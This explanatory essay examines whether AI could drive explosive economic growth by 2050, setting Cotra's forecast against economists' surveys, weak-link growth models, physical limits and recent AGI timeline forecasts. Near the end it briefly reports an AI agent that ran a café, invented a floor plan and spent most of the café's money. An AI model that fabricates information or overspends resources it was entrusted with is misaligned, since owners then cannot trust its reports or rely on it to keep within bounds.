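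She expects general-purpose robots to take over the odd jobs, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing around the same time. Lee expects companies to prefer cheap, specialised machines, with a person nearby to carry parts and make repairs. He would therefore take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong.

The forecast doesn't require machines to do everything. As in AI research, people could move from the automated tasks to the rest. So Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. By the same reasoning, production could grow 100-fold if people did 1% of the work. Both figures assume that workers could move to wherever the remaining jobs were, which Lee doubts.

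A 100-fold rise in 25 years would mean growth of about 20% a year. That would be extraordinary, but far less than the historical reading's lowest output estimate, a 24,000-fold rise. People's share of the work would have to fall to about one part in 24,000 to allow that much growth. So if Lee is right that people will still do 1% of the work in 2050, the world could still change enormously, but not by as much as Cotra expects.

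### Where growth would have to stop

Physics limits both how large an industrial system can get and how fast it can double. The limits on size are better understood, and energy is the clearest. People use about 20 trillion watts, while about 173,000 trillion watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Thirteen doublings of energy use would require nearly all of that sunlight. Under the historical reading, output would have to double 15 to 17 times, so either it would have to grow much faster than energy use or much of industry would have to move into space. The sun's total power would allow about 44 doublings of energy use from today's level.

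Nuclear power could supply more energy than sunlight does, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. After six doublings, energy use would be 64 times today's. If it all came from nuclear power, the waste heat would warm the planet about two-thirds as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

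The supply of sunlight and the production of waste heat set firm limits that no invention can change. Shortages of particular materials set less firm ones. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, but mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in mineral prices would hardly slow growth. Switching from fossil fuels to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen each doubling to nearly two years at present costs, though better technology could shorten it again.

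No known firm limit on doubling speed is anywhere near once a year. Some bacteria copy themselves in about 20 minutes using common elements, so very fast replication is physically possible. Forecasters sometimes treat the speed of living things as an upper limit for machines. A reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design, just as cheetahs don't limit how fast vehicles can go. But bacteria have an easier task than a self-sufficient AI would, because they grow in ready-made food and don't have to build computers.

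No replicator can keep up such a pace for long. A bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram and dividing once an hour would have descendants heavier than the Earth in five and a half days if they never ran out of food. Tiny machines would soon run short of energy and raw materials too, and from then on they could multiply only as fast as they could collect more.

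## Why do most economists expect far less?

The median economist expects the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, hardly faster than it grows now. That figure comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The median was 3% among the 52 people surveyed who work at AI companies or on AI policy. Output would have to grow by about 50% a year or more to match the historical reading of Cotra's "10,000 years".

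The economists expect AI to keep improving, and on average they gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Even in the moderate case, AI could do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days.

### From a few tenths of a point to 1,000% a year

Wiblin described the range of opinion to Cotra as running from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth to more than 1,000% a year, but he didn't say who held which view. Most of the names appear in published estimates. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, is near the bottom of the range, as is the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which builds on his method. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts Acemoglu with Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia,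 whose scenarios reach 18% a year. It also compares the bank Goldman Sachs with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, falls between them. In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual US growth. His estimate had barely changed by 2026. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces the description of a talk in which he expected "human bottlenecks" to limit the increase in growth to about half a point, from 2% to 2.5%. Cotra links to Cowen's half-point estimate as an example of what people who foresee no takeoff expect.

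| Forecaster | Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Output 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 | Generative AI |
| Acemoglu | 0.07 extra points of productivity growth a year | The next ten years |
| Cowen | 0.25 to 0.5 extra points a year | Advanced AI in the United States |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 extra points of labour productivity growth a year | Ten years, in the countries most exposed to AI |
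| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 extra points of productivity growth a year | Ten years |
| Korinek | 18% growth a year | A scenario with AGI |
| Davidson | More than 30% growth a year | Possible this century if machines can replace workers |
| Hanson | The economy doubles every one to three weeks | If the next jump in growth is as large as earlier ones |

Only Hanson's extrapolation exceeds 1,000% a year, a rate at which the economy would double about every three and a half months. Some of the thousandfold gap between the estimates arises because the low ones mostly concern tools like today's over about ten years, while the high ones assume machines that can replace people almost everywhere.

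### How Acemoglu gets less than 0.1% a year

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving per task. This method follows from Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one activity raises total productivity in proportion to that activity's share of the economy.

In the working-paper version, AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages. Companies would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of these tasks, and labour makes up 57% of their total cost, so the total saving is about 15%. The gain in productivity is therefore

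4.6% × 15.4% ≈ 0.7% over ten years

or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then allows for tasks that AI will find harder to learn because success is difficult to define, such as diagnosing a cough. That lowers the gain to about 0.05% a year. With the extra investment AI would bring, MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports, he expects GDP to be 1.1% to 1.6% higher after ten years.

Acemoglu's result depends on the numbers that go into it. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of them and calculated a gain of 0.7 points a year, ten times his. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that he leaves out AI's effect on research. If researchers in more fields could make discoveries by using large amounts of compute, that alone might double productivity growth.

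Even if AI did every task in the economy, savings of 15% would raise productivity by only about 15%, as a one-time gain. This figure assumes that AI will keep saving about a quarter of labour costs, as early chatbots did in experiments, so it isn't a prediction about AGI. Acemoglu's method is a sensible way to estimate what such tools will do in ten years, but it can't be used to test a forecast about AI that replaces the worker and improves itself.

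### 150 years at 2%

More broadly, economists expect little because average US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, whatever people invented. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Productivity has not risen by anything like that much. Someone told in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have predicted that most jobs would disappear, but they did not.

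New technology has sometimes raised growth, but these accelerations faded. Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and productivity* says that past general-purpose technologies, such as the combustion engine and the computer, sped up productivity growth. The computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points a year, according to a study that Karger and colleagues cite. US GDP grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, when the population was also growing faster.

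Cowen also argues that a shortage of intelligence isn't what holds back growth. Over the past few decades, Korea, China and India have brought an enormous number of educated people into the world economy. If intelligence were the constraint, the United States should have benefited from all those new inventors, yet it grew faster in the 1960s than it has recently.

This is good evidence that extra brainpower doesn't turn directly into growth at the technological frontier. But the number of researchers rose by a modest multiple over decades, while AI might multiply it by thousands. Korea and China also grew by 7% to 10% a year for long periods, because they could copy technology that richer countries already had. So when people already know what to build, factories, cities and habits can change fast enough for an economy to grow by much more than 2% a year. The United States has had to wait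 for new ideas, and Cotra expects AI to speed up the search for them more than anything else.

### How one slow task limits the rest

The main theory of why growth has held steady at 2% is that production needs many kinds of work, and the slowest kind, which economists call the weak link, holds back the rest. Conversable Economist uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

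Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, machines take over more and more of the economy's tasks. Those tasks become so cheap that people spend little on them, as happened with food. Most spending goes to work where productivity rises slowly, so growth depends on that work. But the same model allows explosive growth if machines take over every task in both production and research.

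A small example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a house takes two equally important kinds of work, design and construction. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the formula is

output = 2 ÷ (1/design + 1/construction)

Design and construction both start with a productivity of 1, and output is 1. If AI makes design 10 times as productive, output rises to 1.82, and at 100 times it rises to 1.98. Even infinitely fast design would only double output, because construction hasn't changed.

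If the designers who lost their jobs could double the construction workforce, output would quadruple instead. If machines also made construction 100 times as productive, output could rise 200-fold. And if machines could do both kinds of work and kept multiplying, output could grow without limit. The main reply to the weak-link argument is therefore that a slow task limits growth only while it stays slow.

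### What weak links do to a forecast

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula for what happens when machines become infinitely productive at some of the economy's work and everything else stays the same:

rise in output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of spending that goes to the automated work, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti estimate that work people could do from a remote computer makes up about a third of GDP. An unlimited amount of that work would raise output by 19% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, and by 50% if σ is 0.5. It would more than triple output if σ is 0.75.

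The formula assumes that people who lose their work don't move to the remaining tasks. Suppose people start out doing all the work and machines take over 95% of it. With σ at 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if the displaced workers don't move, and about 72-fold if they all move and do the remaining tasks equally well. Both figures are far below the 24,000-fold rise that the historical reading requires.

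Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, with machines gradually taking over research as well as production. If AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950, growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075. The gains come slowly because research has weak links too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, which a computer can do very quickly, but only after a person has decided which matrix to invert.

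In their second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. In the version Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13% by 2040, and by 2050 income per person is 23.5 times what it would be at 2% growth, or more than 30 times today's. So even with weak links, average income in Jones's extreme case would rise by 2050 about as much as DeLong estimates it has since 8000 BC. But the simulation starts with growth of 4.7%, more than twice the actual rate. Total output would also rise much less than it has since 8000 BC, because the population would grow far less.

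The historical data behind these simulations are weak. Nobody kept a record of which tasks machines took over in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate this. When they halve its estimates, the minimum by which machines must have outpaced human workers falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the preliminary draft from March, growth also reached only 9.6% by 2040 in the fast case.

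Critics mostly accept the mathematics. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the divide largely to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), calls much of what Jones says sensible but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. The two disagree about how quickly machines will learn the last few tasks, which past growth rates can't settle.

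### AI as a normal technology

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI would change the economy slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to major technologies such as electricity or the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a laboratory breakthrough can come decades before its main economic effects.

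When factories electrified, owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged the building so that each machine had its own motor. According to AI Frontiers, electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20. If AI that beats every expert arrived in 2032 and spread as slowly as electricity, adoption would finish around 2072. Slow adoption could therefore make Cotra's forecast for 2050 wrong even if nothing limits what AI can do.

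Narayanan thinks that AI can learn much of what it needs only by being used in the real world, where mistakes have serious consequences and each job has its own oddities. In a published conversation with him in 2025, Cotra suggested that AI might learn general skills from millions of attempts at games and simulations, and might then need 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work instead of ten million. Narayanan agreed that if learning from games carried over to open-ended work, it would be strong evidence against his view.

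They also agreed on several other tests. Narayanan said he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably plan a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell. A general personal assistant that worked well without special training for each task would also change his view considerably. So would evidence that AI companies were letting their own systems lead teams and spend significant amounts of money. The agents that do much of the coding at these companies are a step in that direction, but programming is unusually easy to practise and check.

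Cotra also worried that companies might put just enough effort into products to keep investors interested and aim nearly everything else at AI that improves AI. People outside the companies would then see little progress until a far more capable system arrived, one that might master many jobs at once. Narayanan had heard executives describe this strategy, but he thought it unlikely to work because he expected companies to learn much of what they need from customers.

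The best reply to the comparison with electricity is that AI that outperforms every expert could redesign a factory itself, which electric motors couldn't do, or run a new company with no old habits to change. Narayanan doubts that AI could make a company succeed this way, because success means having an edge over competitors, who could run the same AI. That may keep any single company from profiting much, but all of them could still produce far more. He does expect people to let AI run companies and the world to change drastically, but gradually, over decades.

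### Regulation, demand and the wish for human company

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider arguments that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, along with nine objections. They conclude that most of the objections are unlikely to be decisive, but that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of such growth by 2100 at roughly even, provided that someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Cotra's date is 50 years earlier, and her forecast also has to allow for the chance that such AI doesn't arrive in time.

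How much regulation would slow AI's effects is an open question. AI can already read many medical images well, but a hospital that wants to rely on it has to deal with device approval, malpractice law, insurance codes and licensing boards. Governments could also limit data centres, mines or power plants directly. The usual answer is that such rules will weaken because very large profits are at stake, and that a country with strict rules would fall behind one without them. This argument is strongest for chips and robots, which a few willing countries could produce in large numbers. It would fail if the leading countries agreed to go slowly, or if the public in each of them demanded that they do so.

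Demand could also limit growth, because as goods become cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on services that machines haven't improved. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, argues that much of the American economy already consists of inefficient sectors that governments run or subsidise, and that these will adopt AI slowly. But if AI and robots can produce more AI and robots, their owners can reinvest the output in more factories, instead of selling it to consumers, for as long as they expect a return.

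Many people will also prefer a human even when a machine could do the job. Jones and Tonetti mention kindergarten teachers, professional athletes and someone who helps a confused dementia patient through the night. If people kept spending most of their income on such work, measured GDP might grow slowly however fast factory output grew. But such work wouldn't stop machines from multiplying, because it isn't needed to make them. Only human work in the machines' supply chain, such as repairing a mine, could do that.

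This weakens the argument from human preference more than the argument from regulation. A world with thousands of times today's energy and machinery would still fit Cotra's description if people kept paying for human teachers and nurses, but regulation could prevent that world by stopping anyone from building the machinery.

### Do economists doubt the premise or the reasoning?

Tom Cunningham of METR argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If so, economists who assumed AI would become extremely capable should forecast much faster growth. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking respondents to imagine a "rapid" scenario.

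In that scenario, AI and robots surpass people at most intellectual and physical tasks by 2030, and do them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. AI systems that do research finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Respondents were told that regulation, social norms and other obstacles might still delay the use of these systems.

| Group | Growth in the late 2040s, main forecast | Growth in the late 2040s, rapid scenario |
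|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. No group's median forecast came near 30% growth, let alone 50%. The median economist's range in the rapid scenario was 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of growth above 7%.

Karger and colleagues then separated the economists' disagreement about AI (how likely each scenario was) from their disagreement about economics (what would happen to the economy in a given scenario). For growth in 2050, disagreement about AI accounted for 0.3% of the total variation in forecasts, and disagreement about economics for 19.4%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Respondents in a separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely, but their economic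 forecasts were much the same.

In their written explanations, the economists said they expected AI to spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and cars had. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, adds that they worried about ageing populations, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants. Several doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

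The survey is strong evidence against the idea that economists would agree with Cotra if they believed in very capable AI. But it doesn't test her full premise, because "most tasks" leaves out some that could still hold back growth, and in Jones and Tonetti's model growth explodes only once machines can do every task. An economist could, without contradiction, forecast 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario and 50% if machines could do everything.

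Even so, 3.5% looks low for that scenario. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year instead of 2% is about a third larger after 20 years. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, with σ at 0.3, machines would produce that gain if they became infinitely good at only half of the economy's work and the workers they displaced did no other work. So economists who expected AI to surpass people at most tasks must also have expected that much of the economy wouldn't use it, or that it would be only slightly better than the people it replaced.

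Other explanations are possible. The scenario set no upper limit on AI's abilities, so one respondent might have pictured AI slightly better than people and another AI that was vastly better. Some respondents assumed slower progress in robotics than the description stated. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled the forecasts towards them. Only a small fraction of the economists invited finished the survey, which took about eight hours.

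Specialists who build growth models reason more like Cotra. Aghion, Jones and Jones; Jones and Tonetti; and Erdil and Besiroglu all accept that growth could become explosive if machines did everything, including research. For them, the dispute is mostly about whether and when machines will do so. The typical economist in the survey, by contrast, doubts that even extraordinary machines would change the economy quickly.

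### Each side's theory of the other's mistake

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change explain the disagreement by saying that enthusiasts have always believed the next invention would transform the economy, and have always been wrong. In their view, someone could have made an equally persuasive case for television. A detailed story about AI building robots that build more robots doesn't persuade them, even if they can't find the mistake in it, because they expect such stories to leave out delays that nobody thought of. Cotra quoted Hofstadter's law, that things take longer than you expect even when you allow for Hofstadter's law.

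People who expect much faster growth think sceptics assume, before looking, that bottlenecks must exist. They themselves have examined several, found that none would hold growth to 10%, and stopped taking each new one very seriously.

Cotra admitted that she might not be describing the sceptics fairly, but her account fits the survey well. The economists who doubted double-digit growth because it had never happened weren't disputing any particular step in her argument, and a more detailed argument would probably not have persuaded them.

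Each theory is also partly right. Self-driving cars and delivery robots took much longer to spread than their makers expected, for reasons few people had listed in advance. But mathematicians who thought certain famous problems were decades away from a solution were proved wrong in 2026. Cotra wants the two sides to argue more about things they could observe soon, such as how much AI speeds up programmers in controlled trials. The weak-link model gives a reason to also track how many people the AI supply chain still needs, another figure she has asked for.

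## When would the acceleration have to begin, and how good have such forecasts been?

If AI takes over all intellectual work in the early 2030s, as Cotra expects, about 18 years remain before 2050 for the rest of her forecast to happen, compared with almost none if it does so in the late 2040s. How much a delay would matter depends on how fast physical technology advances after AI takes over that work.

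### The latest start that leaves enough time

The historical reading of "10,000 years" requires as much progress between 2025 and 2050 as 290 to 580 years would bring at today's pace. If progress stays at today's pace until AI can do all intellectual work, nearly all of the required progress must come after that point.

Two simple cases show the range. In the fast takeoff, technology advances at its usual pace for one more year while AI improves itself, and then makes 300 years of progress every year. Cotra's own fast scenario is more extreme, with centuries of progress in months or less. In the slow takeoff, technology advances three times as fast as today for five years, and then 20 times as fast. The first speed is Sevilla and Edelman's estimate for science before robots are common, and the second is the top of Amodei's main range for biology.

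| AI does all intellectual work from the start of | Average pace needed until 2050 | Years of progress by 2050, fast takeoff | Years of progress by 2050, slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 13 to 26 times today's | 6,300 | 360 |
| 2032 | 16 to 32 times | 5,100 | 280 |
| 2040 | 28 to 57 times | 2,700 | 130 |
| 2047 | 89 to 186 times | 620 | 31 |

In the fast takeoff, the acceleration could start as late as the beginning of 2047 and still produce 580 years of progress, the highest historical estimate. The slow takeoff would have to start by about mid-2031 to produce even the lowest estimate. That deadline may be too strict, because the pace in the slow case never rises above 20 times today's. If the pace began at three times today's and doubled every three years, starting in mid-2036 would be early enough for the lowest estimate. No row comes close to 10,000 years of progress at today's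 pace.

A five-year delay therefore hardly matters if the takeoff is fast, but it could make the forecast fail if the takeoff is slow, because Cotra's date is then close to the latest the acceleration could begin.

### The 2020 forecast and its mistake

Cotra's best-known forecast put the start much later. In 2020, at Open Philanthropy, she wrote a report estimating when someone could first afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People call it the biological anchors report because she used comparisons with living brains to guess how much compute such AI would need.

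Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews Cotra's method, which began with several guesses at how much compute the AI would require. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The most demanding guess counted all the computation that animal brains had done during evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. Cotra took a weighted average of the guesses, then estimated when the available compute would reach the requirement, treating better algorithms as extra compute. Her median date was about 2050, but in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

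The strange anchors added little error, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. The problem was the growth rate of effective compute, which Cotra assumed would be about 3.6-fold a year and was actually 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. A trillionfold gap in effective compute takes 22 years to close at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 at 10.7-fold. Davidson later published a version of the model with a median of 2043. When John Crox replaced its assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements in 2025, the median moved to 2030.

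Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She took her estimate mostly from one paper about image recognition, then adjusted it towards slower progress. The blogger nostalgebraist complained at the time that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and gave this one as an example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected that people would find a better approach to AI well before the 2050s. None has replaced the old one so far, but he was right that her date was too late.

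Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. The method did poorly at that too, at least on the early side, because it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

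Cotra has done better with shorter-term forecasts. In December 2024 she entered a public survey about AI progress in 2025, with questions on benchmarks, dangerous capabilities, revenue and public opinion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that she came third of 421 people, though AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* puts the number of entrants at 413.

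Cotra placed third but still made some large errors. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. She also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $17 billion a year by December 2025, but they were earning about $30.5 billion.

In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts in Planned Obsolescence for the end of that year. She gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI R&D, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and slow its progress by less than a quarter. She gave a 5% chance that AI would beat top human experts in every field and a 2.5% chance that it would be self-sufficient. Her median forecast for the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was 24 hours, and the record at the time of the forecast was just under five hours.

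Within weeks she thought the last figure was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, although the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. It solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. In March, she guessed in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

METR's November measurement of up to 27 hours for public models was close to Cotra's January forecast and well below her corrected figure of 100 hours. But METR had switched to harder tasks by then, and her 100 hours referred to the old ones, so it isn't certain which forecast was better.

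She kept the 10% for automated AI R&D. Research also takes judgement and creativity, in which AI still seemed worse than people, and she thought full automation much more likely in the next three to five years than in 2026. But she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out 2026. According to METR, Anthropic had not reached full automation by October, but an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen, so this is little evidence against her forecast.

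Her January list also included ten tasks in five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each of the easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the harder ones. She scored them in August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Field | Easier task | By August | Harder task | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
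| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent long text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

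AI had solved open problems in mathematics, but several people doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write the paper. No AI had planned a wedding, which Cotra blamed on poor reliability and judgement. Overall, she thought AI was passing these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

Cotra decided not to automatically raise her probabilities for the extreme milestones. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which are also easier for AI. Several people whose judgement she respected had also told her in January that her forecasts were too optimistic about AI's abilities.

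### How much a good year proves about 2050

Epoch AI checked whether the survey favoured people who expect advanced AI soon. It asked entrants when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who gave dates after 2030 predicted 2025 slightly better than those who said 2030 or earlier, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone can therefore predict next year's benchmark scores well and hold almost any view of 2050.

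Small errors in a growth rate also take time to show. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year and a forecaster assumes 3.6-fold, the forecast is too low by a factor of three after one year and by a factor of about 50,000 after ten. A forecaster could do well in every annual survey and still be wrong by decades on a long-range forecast.

The survey also had no questions about how quickly factories could copy themselves or whether robots would learn to repair a mine. Cotra's 2050 forecast depends on both, and nobody has a track record of predicting either. But her record is evidence against the suspicion that she habitually expects too much too soon. She was too optimistic about most benchmarks in 2025, but too cautious about revenue that year and about most of her 2026 tasks, and far too cautious in 2020.

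### Other forecasters' dates in late 2026

Forecasts for "AGI" often disagree because people have different milestones in mind. For example, AI might replace a company's software engineers well before its researchers, and its researchers well before it replaces experts in every other field.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates earlier more than once in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast the arrival of an automated coder, a coding AI that an AI company would give up its human software engineers to keep. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the group moved its dates only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

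METR's report on Anthropic then changed the group's view within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. With AI at that level, a company would choose AI researchers with no people over the world's best human researchers with no AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

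They calculated from METR's findings that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance, and they couldn't determine why the model was wrong. They based their new date on a repaired version of that model and on several simpler extrapolations. The extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, though one used staff estimates of their own speed, which METR has found unreliable.

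Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also wondered why they had needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months.

Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI companies didn't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

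Later that month, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. They discussed the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. They differed mainly about the software loop. Erdil doubts that AI could make ten years of progress in about six months by making better use of a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated, most likely in 2027, and thinks the resulting acceleration would quickly remove weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data.

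| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
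| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Cotra, October 2025 | AI better than top experts at all remote work | Probably in the early 2030s |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than most professionals in every desk job | Median of 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than most professionals in every desk job | Median of 2050 |

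The last two come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which polled a panel in April and May, before METR's report and before most of the year's results in mathematics. The panel gave dates for when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens in this century.

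Someone who accepts the superforecasters' median can give Cotra's forecast at most about even odds, and only if they are sure takeoff will be fast. Erdil's median of 2040 leaves ten years before 2050, and progress over that decade would have to average 28 to 57 times today's pace. Kokotajlo's and Christiano's dates leave just enough time even for a slow takeoff.

Later dates remain plausible, for reasons Wiblin (2026) set out in July in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can run AI research alone, or whether current training methods can teach all of them. It is also unclear how much practice on tasks with checkable answers helps with messy ones. An AI that managed a café in Stockholm arranged its electricity and broadband and supervised two baristas, but it invented a floor plan and used up most of the café's money in two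 months. If compute is the bottleneck, fully automating AI research might only double its pace.

Wiblin added that by 2030 AI companies will be using a large share of the chips that factories make, so they could no longer grow by taking chips from phones and games consoles. If full automation hasn't arrived by then, progress may slow, which would make a start in the 2040s more likely than today's trends suggest. Even so, he had shortened his own estimate by about a year.

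### Too slow for 18 months, too early before that

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the previous 18 months of progress with what he, superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and the public had expected.

| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
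| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July |
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

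Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, which he says partly explains his errors.

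Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result favors his own view, but he also reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The big surprises were in what AI could do and how much people would pay for it, and neither has yet changed the wider economy much.

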